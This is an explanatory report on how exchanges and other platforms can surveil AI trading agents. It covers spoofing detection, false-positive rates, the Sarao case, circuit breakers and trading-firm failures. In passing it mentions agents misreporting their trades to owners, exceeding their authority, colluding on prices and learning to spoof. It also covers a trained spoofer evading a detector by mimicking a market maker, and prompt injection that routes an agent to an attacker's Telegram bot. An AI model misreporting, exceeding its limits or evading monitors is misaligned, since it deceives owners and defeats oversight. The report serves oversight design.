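# How exchanges, payment networks and cloud platforms can watch AI agents

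## What a shared platform can see that an agent's owner cannot

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan and take a series of actions through software tools with little human direction. Most current agents run a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, in a loop. The model proposes a step, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. With access to a brokerage account, a payment card or a code repository, an agent can trade, shop or write software for its owner, the person or organisation that runs it and on whose behalf it acts.

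Very little of what an AI agent does stays on its owner's machines. Its orders go to an exchange, its payments cross a bank or card network, its program often runs on a rented server, and the model usually belongs to a company that sells access to it. Each of these is a venue, meaning shared infrastructure through which many owners' agents act. A venue's operator is the organisation that runs it and can set its rules. Many operators already practise surveillance, which here means systematically collecting and analysing participants' activity to find harmful or abnormal conduct. Stock exchanges have done this to automated traders for decades. Whether surveillance works on AI agents depends on what an operator can observe that an owner cannot, and on what the operator can do in response.

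### How far agents trade on their own

Autonomous trading by AI agents has not yet gone very far in professional markets. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, drew on discussions with member firms. It found AI mostly in small modules of larger trading systems, where it might forecast a price or estimate how easily a large order will sell. Humans supervise those systems, and limits on price and order size sit outside the AI. As far as FMSB understood, generative AI, the kind that produces text and code, was not trading directly at all. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator, AFM, described fully autonomous trading by agents as "not widespread". *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a June speech for the Bank of England, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research,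 but its source is the FMSB review, so it is not independent evidence.

News reports from November are consistent with this. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reported that nearly half of surveyed firms had generative AI in production. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, found that professional traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

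Small investors are adopting agents faster. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported in September that the US brokerage Robinhood was opening trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Over 150,000 of them had already opened agent accounts through an earlier version for technical users, and Robinhood put agent activity at nearly 30 million transactions a day. That is around 200 per account, implausibly many trades for ordinary customers, so the count probably includes things like price checks and order changes.

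Robinhood customers approve each order by default. They can switch approvals off but remain responsible for any loss, according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026). The crypto exchange Coinbase has a similar service. Since June, it has let assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and pay within limits that the user sets. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) reported that launch alongside a warning from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, that trading agents can exceed their authority. The least supervised agents therefore seem to belong to the owners with the fewest resources for checking them.

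### One order and the records it leaves

Suppose an owner types one of Roberts's example instructions, "Buy $200 of Ford stock", to an agent on a rented cloud server. The brokerage account is empty but can draw on the owner's bank account.

The agent's program logs the instruction and every step that follows. The owner can read the whole log. The owner can also edit or delete it, and so can the agent if its permissions on the server are wide enough.

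To decide on a step, the program sends the model provider the instruction and some context, such as the account balance and Ford's current price. The provider then has that text, the model's reply, the time and the customer's account details. Its terms of service determine how long it keeps them and whether its staff or automatic filters may read them. The provider learns whether the purchase went through only if the program sends back the result, and it has no independent way to check.

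The cloud host has a less detailed record. It knows who rents the server, when the server ran and which addresses it contacted. Encryption normally hides the content of the traffic, so the host can tell that a customer's machine contacted a model provider and then a broker, but little more.

The broker now asks the owner's bank for $200. The payment network passes on the amount, the time and the two accounts, all of which the banks and the network's operator can read. The message doesn't mention Ford, and it need not show that software started the payment.

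Of the outside parties, the broker knows the most. It knows the customer, the order, and perhaps whether the order came through a connection reserved for agents. It passes the order to an exchange or, as is common for small orders in the United States, to a trading firm that fills it from its own holdings. An exchange records the price, quantity, exact time and broker's identity, but ordinarily not the customer's name. The owner receives $200 of Ford stock, and the public can see the trade as a line in a price feed.

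So six parties each hold part of the record of one small purchase. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this cross-organisational opacity. Each organisation's logs, identity systems and monitoring stop at its own boundary unless somebody builds the infrastructure to connect them. Researchers at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research group, wrote the paper for the country's industry department.

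### Four hundred small sales

A $200 order harms nobody, and neither does a much larger one on its own. Suppose 10 million of a company's shares trade each day. Four hundred owners each have an agent that holds some of these shares, and each owner has capped its agent's sales at 1% of daily volume. One morning every agent sells 20,000 shares, which is 0.2% of daily volume and a fifth of its cap. All 400 owners can check their logs and find nothing wrong, because each agent's sale was within its cap.

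The exchange, meanwhile, has received orders to sell 8 million shares:

400 × 0.2% = 80% of a normal day's volume.

If the orders arrive within ten minutes, they come to about 31 times what the exchange normally handles in that time, assuming a trading day of six and a half hours and an even flow of trade. Tighter caps could keep the total to 10%, but each owner would have to cap its agent at 0.025%, and no owner can work out that number without knowing that there are 399 others.

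This can happen without the agents communicating. They only need to react alike to the same signal, which is more likely when their decisions are more correlated. AFM warns that models can amplify one another even when every firm follows sound practice, with results that no single participant can foresee or control. Robinhood's service gives some reason to take this seriously, because in the demonstration Roberts watched, the customer chose from three models.

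Adding up small incidents is useful outside finance too. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social site for AI agents, which found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts for other agents to follow. Sixty were duplicates from one source. The site's operator can count all these attempts, while an organisation whose agent read one of the posts might notice only a single odd action, such as an unexpected request to a website, and dismiss it.

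Operators also hold records that neither the agent nor its owner can alter. If an agent tells its owner that it sold 5,000 shares when it sold 20,000, the exchange's record will show the correct number. For settings without a central record-keeper, Reid and colleagues propose a shared log in which each participant cryptographically signs the entries about its own agents, so that later tampering can be detected. They note that a signature proves only that the participant vouched for the entry, not that the action took place. An exchange's record of a trade is better evidence because the trade happens on the exchange's own system.

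Owners have good reason to look for mistakes that cost them money, but less reason to look for misconduct that earns them money. The clearest case is pricing agents that learn to keep prices high by reacting to each other, without any agreement between their owners. Reid and colleagues observe that the owners typically gain from this while customers pay higher prices. They conclude that a shared agreement has to make owners monitor for collusion, and that the marketplace should also watch the whole population of agents. A marketplace operator has no stake in whether a given agent completes its task, but it does have other interests. An exchange earns fees on volume, and a broker that has just launched an agent service will be reluctant to suspend the agents.

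### What the operator lacks

The exchange in the example knows that 400 accounts sold, but it does not have the agents' instructions or their models' reasoning, which the owners and model providers hold. It therefore cannot tell from an order alone whether the owner needed cash, the agent acted on a false report, or somebody was trying to push the price down.

In April 2025, as AFM recounts, an account on X with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%, and it fell back when the White House denied the story. Anyone watching the orders could see the sharp move, but they couldn't tell from the orders that the news was false, because true news would have produced much the same buying and the evidence against the story lay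 outside the market.

The operator also has no record of what the same agents do elsewhere. If the 400 spread their orders evenly over four exchanges, each exchange receives orders from 100 sellers for 20% of daily volume, which is unusual but much less alarming than 80%. An agent might also sell shares on one exchange and bet on their fall at another, and neither operator would have a record of both trades.

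### Why control moves away from the owner

How much an owner can fix alone depends on who owns the other agents that its agents interact with. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, as when an insurer uses a chain of agents to process claims. The organisation can read every log, rewrite every instruction and switch off the whole system. If one firm had owned all 400 sellers, the 80% would have appeared in its own books.

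Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, which they write together or accept from a mediating party. Online marketplaces are an example, and by the same logic, so are stock exchanges. Each owner controls its own agent but cannot inspect the others, and it cannot reverse a deal alone once the deal has reached another organisation. An owner who tells its agent to limit its use of a shared resource also loses out to owners who do not, so Reid and colleagues argue that the shared framework has to enforce the limits. They cite simulations in which language models with neutral instructions drew on a common resource such as a fishery. In most rounds, the models exhausted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available.

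In open environments, agents deal with strangers over public infrastructure, and no central authority can set rules for all of them. An owner can restrict its own agent and verify each counterparty. Anything more requires many parties to build voluntary standards and public systems together, such as systems for identifying agents. Individual operators still have some power. For example, a cloud host can shut down a customer's server.

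Owners can also change tier without noticing. A company may design a customer-service agent for human customers and think of it as an internal system, but the tier changes when a customer uses their own agent to contact it.

The tiers sort problems but do not show that operators handle them well. Much of the federated tier also does not exist yet. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that companies rarely connected agents to each other by design, and several of their examples, such as automated negotiation with suppliers, still have humans on the other side.

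### Three tests

An operator's position is worth something against a particular harm only if three things are true:

1. The harm leaves a trace at the venue.
2. The operator can separate that trace from normal activity.
3. The operator can act in time to prevent or limit the damage.

The 400 sales easily pass the first test. They pass the second if the exchange can distinguish them from the rush of selling that follows an honest profit warning. They pass the third only if an automatic control intervenes, because a person would have only ten minutes to understand what is happening and decide to stop it.

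Other harms are harder for a platform to detect. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used planted instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram. If a trading agent were compromised this way, its exchange would have a record of any resulting orders but not of the conversation. Pricing agents that keep each other's prices high leave a trace in matching price rises, but prices can also rise together when everyone's costs go up.

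Operators have some influence over the third test because they can delay agents' actions. Reid and colleagues' list of controls includes a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, which gives operators, regulators and other agents more time to respond. The delay would also hold up harmless orders.

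## How stock exchanges detect suspicious trading

An exchange receives a stream of messages that place, change or cancel orders to buy or sell a quantity at a stated price. The exchange adds its own record when an order trades. Surveillance software uses these messages and records to rebuild the order book, the list of unfilled orders at each price, as it stood at any moment of the day.

Unfilled orders matter because some misconduct barely shows in completed trades. In spoofing, a trader places orders they mean to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) cites an experiment by Leangarun and colleagues in which a neural network was given only records of completed trades. The network could recognise a pump-and-dump, where a trader pushes a price up and then sells to the buyers who followed, but not spoofing.

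### From alert to penalty

The software searches the rebuilt order book using pattern rules, each of which defines one kind of misconduct by measurable conditions. When activity meets those conditions, the software raises an alert. An analyst then replays the orders, looks for news that would explain them and checks whether the same account has triggered alerts before. If the activity still looks odd, the exchange asks the member firm (the broker or trading company that sent the orders) who the customer was and what the orders were for.

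If the exchange receives a satisfactory explanation, it closes the matter. Otherwise, it can discipline the member under its own rulebook, but it generally has to refer the member's customer to a regulator, which can demand emails and bank records and seek fines. Only a prosecutor can bring criminal charges.

US exchanges contract out much of this work to FINRA. Cook wrote in *Advancing FINRA's Mission With AI* in October 2025 that FINRA watches trading across markets for 26 organisations that run 35 share and options exchanges. FINRA investigates what falls within its jurisdiction and refers the rest to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or another agency.

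Exchanges can run only the early steps in real time, such as counting a trader's messages or measuring a price jump. Detecting patterns that span several US exchanges generally has to wait until the next day, because brokers have until 8 a.m. on the following trading day to file their records with the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that links orders across markets. Reviewing the activity and questioning the member firm can then take weeks, and a penalty can take years.

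### What a spoofing rule measures

Suppose a share trades at about $10, the average order is for 200 shares, and the book holds 6,000 shares on each side. One trader does the following:

| Time | Trader's action | Best bid | Best offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | Buys 1,000 shares at $10.02 | $10.00 | $10.02 |
| 10:00:05.0 | Places three orders to buy 5,000 shares each, at $9.99, $9.98 and $9.97 | $10.00 | $10.02 |
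| 10:00:07.4 | Sells 1,000 shares at $10.05 | $10.05 | $10.07 |
| 10:00:07.6 | Cancels all three buy orders | $10.05 | $10.07 |

Between the second and third steps, other traders mistake the 15,000 shares for real demand and raise their bids. The trader earns $30 before fees, so the scheme is worth doing only if a program can repeat it all day.

A spoofing rule turns this sequence into numbers. Each of the three orders is 25 times the average size, and together they are 15 times the sale on the opposite side. They stay in the book for 2.6 seconds without filling and push the buy side to 21,000 shares, 3.5 times the sell side. The trader cancels them 0.2 seconds after selling. A rule might raise an alert when an account cancels orders at least ten times as large as its trade on the other side, within a second of that trade, on five occasions in a day. (These thresholds are invented.)

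The sequence of trades and orders matters as much as their sizes. Byrd describes the same actions in two sequences. In the first, a trader buys, places three orders to buy below the market price, sells, and then cancels all three orders, which fits spoofing. In the second, the trader places and cancels one of those orders before selling and places the other two after the sale, so those two cannot have helped it.

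Honest traders can come close to these thresholds. A market maker, a firm that continuously offers both to buy and to sell, cancels most of its orders because it has to reprice them whenever the market moves. Loosening the rule avoids flagging the market maker, but spoofers can also learn from it how far they can go without being flagged. They can also split their orders among several accounts so that no single account crosses a threshold.

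### The Sarao case

Navinder Sarao traded from his home in the United Kingdom, mainly in the E-mini, an S&P 500 futures contract on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). *Criminal Complaint* (LaBerta, 2015), an FBI agent's sworn statement, describes his order records. On the morning of April 27, 2010, Sarao placed five sell orders totaling 2,700 contracts, when the average order in a sample of the market was for seven. His program modified the orders 1,967 times in under seven minutes, mostly to keep them two or three price steps above the best offer, and then cancelled them all unfilled. He ran the program 60 times that day and made about $821,000 from his other trades.

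The CME had already contacted Sarao in March 2009 about orders that he entered and cancelled before the market opened. On March 23, 2010, it told his broker that he had just received 1,613 reject messages in five minutes, which LaBerta took to mean that other traders had tried to fill orders Sarao had already cancelled. The broker's compliance staff found an automated program deleting huge numbers of orders and told Sarao that this was not allowed. He apologised and said he had been showing a friend what high-frequency traders do all day.

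On May 6, 2010, the CME wrote to Sarao again, reminding him that traders must enter pre-opening orders in good faith. That afternoon, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, in what is now called the flash crash. Sarao's program ran from 11:17 a.m. until 1:40 p.m., minutes before the steepest fall, and his orders made up 20 to 29% of all E-mini sell orders in the book. Later that month he told his broker that he had called the CME "and told em to kiss my ass". When the German exchange Eurex questioned him in July, he replied that he entered and deleted every order by hand.

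Charges became public in April 2015, six years after the CME's first contact. *Release Number 7156-15* (2015), from the US futures regulator, the CFTC, alleged that his program had put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the market just before the crash. He settled the next year and admitted manipulating the price on at least 12 days and trying to tens of thousands of times, as late as April 2015, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16* (2016). FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* reports a monetary penalty of more than $38 million, a permanent trading ban, and guilty pleas to spoofing and wire fraud.

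Proving Sarao's purpose was harder than detecting his orders. The CME required each order to carry a code identifying the trader, so it could link all of his orders. The orders of May 6 stood for over two hours, so a rule that measured only time to cancellation might have missed them, but the program replaced or modified them more than 19,000 times, which a rule could also have measured. The best evidence of his purpose was in his emails. In one from June 2009, which his broker had but the exchange did not, he asked for a function to cancel an order "if the market gets close".

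US futures law also had no explicit ban on spoofing until Congress added one in July 2010, and the spoofing charge against Sarao covered a single day in 2014. But manipulation was already illegal, and his broker could have closed his account on much weaker evidence than a prosecutor needs.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false positives, alerts raised by harmless activity, when the harm it looks for is rare. Suppose an exchange screens 1,000,000 agents, of which 100 are harmful, with a detector that catches 99% of the harmful agents and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others:

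- Correct alerts: 100 × 99% = 99
- False positives: 999,900 × 0.5% ≈ 5,000
- Share of alerts that are correct: 99 ÷ 5,099 ≈ 2%

At half an hour per alert, finding those 99 agents takes about 2,550 hours, well over a year of one analyst's time. A perfect catch rate would add only one more agent. The exchange would have to cut the rate of wrongful flags from 0.5% to about 0.01% for half of the alerts to be right.

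Adding another check helps a lot if the checks make different errors. If the new check keeps 90% of the correct alerts and only 1% of the false ones, about 89 correct and 50 false alerts remain, so 64% of the remaining alerts are correct. But two checks that both rely on order cancellations will tend to flag the same innocent market makers, so the gain is much smaller.

Test results can hide the problem, because developers need plenty of examples of harmful behavior to train a detector. Byrd trained a spoofing detector on 2.6 million short sequences of actions from a simulated market, and spoofers produced about 3.2% of them. If harmful cases were that common, about 87% of alerts from the detector in the calculation above would be correct, compared with 2% when one agent in 10,000 is harmful.

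### Events, reports and referrals

According to its *Key Statistics*, FINRA processed an average of 716 billion market events a day in 2024, such as orders, changes and trades. If a rule wrongly flagged one event in a billion, it would still raise about 716 false alerts a day. FINRA sent 1,369 market abuse referrals to the SEC, other regulators and law enforcement that year. In 2020 it sent 1,781, though it processed less than half as many events. Referrals exclude the cases that FINRA handles itself, so the fall does not show that abuse declined. FINRA's table has no count of alerts, so outsiders cannot work out how many were right.

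ESMA's *Report On Suspicious Transaction and Order Reports (STORs)* (2025), from the EU's markets authority, counted 6,763 notifications of suspicious trades and orders to Europe's national regulators in 2024. Brokers and other investment firms sent 76% of them, and trading venues sent 12%. Investment firms far outnumber exchanges and know their customers, so a broker such as Robinhood is probably at least as important as the exchange for spotting a misbehaving agent.

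About 41% of the EU notifications concerned manipulation, and most of the rest concerned insider dealing (trading on confidential information). In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) received 3,806 suspicious reports in 2025, of which 679, or about 18%, concerned manipulation. The EU and UK figures both count suspicions, not proven cases.

The effect of surveillance on misconduct is harder to measure, because better detection can turn up more cases even while misconduct falls. *Global Market Surveillance* (Cumming and Johan, 2008) surveyed 25 jurisdictions and found that those with broader surveillance, especially across markets, had more active trading. Busy markets can also afford better surveillance, so the active trading may be a cause of the surveillance rather than a result.

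Aitken, Cumming and Zhan (2015), in *Exchange Trading Rules, Surveillance and Suspected Insider Trading*, compared 22 exchanges from 2003 to mid-2011. More detailed trading rules and surveillance were associated with fewer suspected cases of insider trading but higher profits per case. Perhaps surveillance deters small offenders, while the remaining ones wait for bigger opportunities. This evidence is only indirect for spoofing, since insider trading leaves different traces.

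### Regulators' own AI tools

Several years ago, FINRA moved most of its surveillance for market manipulation from written rules to deep learning, which uses large neural networks. In FINRA's podcast *Deep Learning* (2022), two of the staff responsible explained that the networks learn from examples of suspicious activity, much as image-recognition software learns from pictures. Examples of some kinds of manipulation are scarce, so staff have to find or construct more. The networks also have no written rules that staff can read to check them. People review everything the networks flag and choose new examples for retraining.

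Other regulators announced AI tools in 2026. *South Korea Deploys AI Enabled System To Detect Crypto Market Manipulation* (Faridi, 2026) reported in August that the country's financial regulator had built and deployed its own system to detect unfair trading in real time across thousands of crypto tokens. The FCA has been more tentative. In June, its chief executive said it was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" for monitoring wholesale markets (Rathi, 2026, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*). By October, he suggested in a draft speech that agents could review cases and flag gaps, while human specialists would still judge possible AI-driven manipulation (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*). The draft gave no timetable.

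At an April hearing covered by FedScoop, a member of Congress said that the CFTC's staff had fallen 20% since the end of fiscal 2024, and the agency's chairman, Michael Selig, replied that it was building new AI and automated surveillance tools. Selig has also said that AI helps the agency decide where to investigate and when to issue a subpoena, according to ForkLog's *CFTC Utilizes AI to Detect Insider Trading*.

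Using AI to sort alerts could save many of the analyst hours in the calculation above. But the AI could dismiss correct alerts, so a regulator would need people to check a sample of those it dismisses.

### When the trader has no intent

US futures law defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". CFTC guidance, which Byrd quotes, says that reckless trading does not count as spoofing. Intent also mattered in other parts of the Sarao case. Prosecutors charged Sarao with manipulating prices "knowingly and intentionally", and the CME's warning was about good faith.

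Byrd tested whether software could learn to spoof without anyone intending it to. The simulated market had about a thousand simple traders, including ten fast ones that predicted prices from the order book. Byrd added an agent that used reinforcement learning, or trial and error, to maximize its trading profit minus a small cost per request. The agent could buy, sell, place a buy order slightly below the market, cancel its orders or wait. Nobody told it to spoof, but it learned that spoofing earned the most. Byrd concludes that such inadvertent spoofing may not currently break US law.

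Byrd then used a spoofing detector to change the agent's incentives. The detector gave the agent's last 20 actions a score between 0 and 1, and the reward for closing a profitable position became:

adjusted reward = profit × (1 − spoofing score)

The agent stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before. An owner has to be willing to accept the lower profit. A dishonest owner could also train an agent to evade a detector. Byrd cites work by Wang and colleagues in which a spoofing agent learned to disguise itself as a market maker while a detector learned to recognize it anyway.

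Learning agents can also manipulate prices without cancelling orders. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) simulates a market in which a trade of size *v* moves the price in proportion to *v* to the power 0.1. If buying one unit raises the price by one step, ten such purchases raise it by ten steps, but a single sale of ten units lowers it by only about 1.3 steps. A trader who buys gradually and then sells all the shares quickly can therefore expect a profit, as long as trading costs don't use it up.

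Tsaknaki and colleagues found that, at moderate volatility, a reinforcement learning agent discovered profitable strategies of this kind from limited data, with no description of how prices respond to trades. At high volatility, none of the methods they tried found any. They built a market in which manipulation was possible, so the result does not show how often real markets allow it. But every order this agent places is executed, so a rule based on cancelled orders would never raise an alert, and a law against placing orders with the intent to cancel them would not apply.

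The FCA's June 2026 horizon scan warns that surveillance may fail to recognise manipulation that emerges, without any human intending it, when agents interact. In one of its hypothetical examples, a firm tells an agent to increase its holdings and the agent starts a pump-and-dump.

EU law depends less on intent. Exchanges must report orders and cancellations that "could constitute" manipulation. The legal definition of manipulation covers orders likely to send a misleading signal, unless the trader can show a legitimate reason for them. A learning agent's orders can meet that definition whatever its owner intended.

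An exchange's questions could still matter under US law. An owner who hasn't heard that an agent's orders look like spoofing can plausibly call it an accident, but that explanation becomes much harder to believe if the owner leaves the agent running unchanged after the exchange asks about the orders.

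## Trading halts, price limits and kill switches

The authorities took six years to charge Sarao, but a faulty program can do most of its damage in minutes. Exchanges and brokers therefore also use automatic controls that respond to the effects of orders, regardless of the sender's intent.

A pre-trade check rejects an order before it reaches the market if, for example, the order is too large for the customer's account. Brokers run most of these checks, but exchanges have some too. In November 2025 the US exchange 24X adopted a rule to reject orders priced far from the best available bid or offer, according to PRIA's *Exchange Shields Traders from Wild Price Blunders in All Sessions*. A price band prevents one share from trading outside a set price range, and a market-wide halt stops trading in every share at once. Both are circuit breakers, rules that automatically slow or stop activity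 when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. A kill switch stops a single participant from trading and cancels its unfilled orders.

The 400 agents in the earlier example, which each sold 0.2% of a company's daily volume, would pass any reasonable pre-trade check. A kill switch would be little use, because none of the 400 stands out. A market-wide halt would not respond to a fall in one company's shares. The price band would act, but only after their selling had moved the price a long way.

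### The limits on a $100 share

The US price band rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, began as a pilot that the SEC approved in 2012 and became permanent in 2019. The LULD Plan sets the band for a large company's share at 5% either side of a reference price, which is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, the share can trade between $95 and $105. When sellers push the price down, the rule works as follows:

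1. The lowest offer reaches $95. Nobody can trade below that price, and a 15-second wait begins.
2. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $95 within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, trading continues.
3. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which applies on every US exchange. It can extend the pause by another five minutes.
4. The share reopens with an auction on its listing exchange, as Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* explains. The auction collects orders and fills as many as it can at a single price.

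In the last 25 minutes of the day the band doubles, to between $90 and $110.

Because the reference price follows the market, the rule pauses trading after a sudden fall but not a steady one. If the share falls from $100 to $90 over ten minutes, losing $1 a minute, the five-minute average stays only about $2.50 above the current price. That gap is well within the band, so trading continues.

Most waits at a price limit end without a trading pause. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counted 97,195 such waits in 2025, of which 10,763, or about 11%, led to a pause. That is an average of 43 pauses per trading day. About 65% of the pauses were in smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more. The thousand or so largest companies together had fewer than one pause a day.

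Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close:

| Fall | Level, if the index closed at 6,000 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt |
| 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day |

The 15-minute halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can happen once a day.

These limits cover the normal trading day, but US exchanges expect to open overnight from December 6, 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets much wider bands for the hours between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. The lower limit is 20% below the day's close or the last sale before 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper limit is 20% above whichever is higher. A share that closed at $100 and last sold at $104 could trade anywhere from $80 to $124.80. Reaching a limit will not cause an automatic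 pause, although the listing exchange can halt trading in the share for the rest of the night. Agents can trade while their owners are asleep, so the loosest limits will apply when many owners are least able to step in.

### The five-second pause of May 2010

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 tested several controls within a few minutes. That afternoon, a fund manager was using an automated program to sell E-mini futures, the contracts that Sarao traded. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program aimed each minute to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

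High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought from the program for about nine minutes and then started selling too. Soon they passed the same contracts back and forth among themselves. All these trades counted as volume, so the program sold faster even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. New York time. Over the same period, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 in total, while investors adding to theirs bought about 50,000.

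At 2:45:28 a CME control called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It acts when the next trades would set off a chain of automatic sell orders and carry the price beyond a set range. After the pause, selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the original seller, the fund manager's program, kept selling until 2:51.

CME Group (2010) credited the orders that other traders entered, changed or cancelled during the pause. The official SEC and CFTC report, which the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) reproduces in part, agreed that the pause had helped and said that such pauses give algorithms time to reset. The price turned so soon after the pause that coincidence seems unlikely, though the CME was praising its own control and nobody can know what would have happened without it. An advisory committee later said that the five-second pause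 had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

The controls on the stock market did much less. The market-wide circuit breaker required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%. Benzinga's *SEC Report* quotes the regulators' finding that the crash triggered no market-wide halts. Many firms stopped trading, and some sell orders were matched with bids of one cent, which market makers had posted only to satisfy a rule that they always quote a price. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but its competitors did not. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' view that this made the crash worse, probably because orders moved to exchanges with even fewer buyers.

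Everyone in the market noticed the fall, but nobody could explain it in time to choose a response. Investigators needed almost five months to reconstruct what had happened from many firms' records.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a circuit breaker for individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that a 10% move within five minutes would halt trading in a share for five minutes on all US exchanges. The breaker acted after the damaging trades had taken place, and one mistaken trade could trigger it. According to the SEC, the exchanges proposed replacing it in 2011 with Limit Up-Limit Down, which would prevent trades outside a set price band.

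### Two firms that couldn't stop themselves

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, according to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm. The new code reused an old setting, which still switched on an abandoned function on the eighth server. That function no longer counted the shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders.

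When the market opened on August 1, 2012, Knight's systems turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. Before the opening, its systems had sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named the abandoned function, but nobody acted on them. While looking for the fault, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on the abandoned function there too.

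Knight had no pre-trade check that compared its orders with its capital. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the system that sent the orders. The new single-stock circuit breakers halted only a few stocks because most prices moved less than 10%. Knight was buying some stocks and selling others, so its trades didn't push the whole market towards a halt either.

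According to press reports, staff at the New York Stock Exchange noticed the abnormal volume within minutes and contacted Knight, which had no ready procedure for shutting down. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. If the losses built up evenly, a kill switch used after five minutes would have prevented around $400 million of them.

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units. This created an order worth $444 billion, according to UK regulators' 2024 penalty notices. The bank's pre-trade checks blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm that was supposed to sell it over the day.

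A pop-up had listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss the whole list without scrolling. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader noticed and cancelled the order. Citigroup's monitoring staff were slow to escalate the alerts they received. Sweden's main share index briefly fell about 8%, and the Stockholm exchange let the trades stand.

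At both firms, a strict limit close to the source would have prevented more harm than any halt on an exchange. Both also had warnings that depended on a person reading them. If a Robinhood customer has switched off order approvals, nobody is there to read a warning, so an agent's limits need to reject bad orders outright.

### Whether halts calm selling or speed it up

The exchanges that run the LULD Plan believe price bands have reduced the harm from sudden price moves. But they are judging their own rule, and a count of pauses cannot show how prices would have moved without the pauses. Most of the evidence about market-wide halts comes from a few dramatic days.

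China's circuit breaker took effect on January 4, 2016, and lasted four trading days. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On the first day, the index fell 5%, and the loss reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On January 7, the loss reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the breaker that evening.

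Traders who expected the market to close had good reason to sell before it did, and the two thresholds were close together. An index that is down 5% has to fall only another 2.1% to be down 7%. In the United States, an index that is down 7% has to fall another 6.5% to reach the next threshold, at 13%.

Chinese shares had other problems that week, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. On January 11, with no breaker in force, the CSI 300 again fell about 5% but did not go on to fall 7%. That fits the idea that the breaker had sped up the selling, though it is only one day of evidence.

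Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing explain how this can happen in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). Their model has two investors, an optimist and a pessimist, and the optimist borrows to buy more shares. Suppose the optimist has $100 and borrows another $100 to buy $200 of shares. While the market is open, the optimist can always repay the loan by selling a little at a time as the price falls. But if trading stops and the shares lose half their value before it resumes, the optimist has nothing left after repaying the loan.

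The optimist therefore has to pay off the loan before a halt. The only buyer is the pessimist, who values the shares less, so the price drops. In the model, prices become more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it, which economists call the magnet effect. The breaker also narrows the day's price range, so a narrower range does not prove that a halt calmed the market.

The US experience of March 2020 looks better. As the pandemic spread, 7% falls in the index halted trading on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, but the index never fell as far as 13% in a day. It closed down more than 7% on the first three days and less than 7% on the fourth. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But the first three came within about five minutes of the opening, which left traders little time to rush to sell before the threshold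 was reached. Only the March 18 halt, which came in the early afternoon, really tests the magnet effect.

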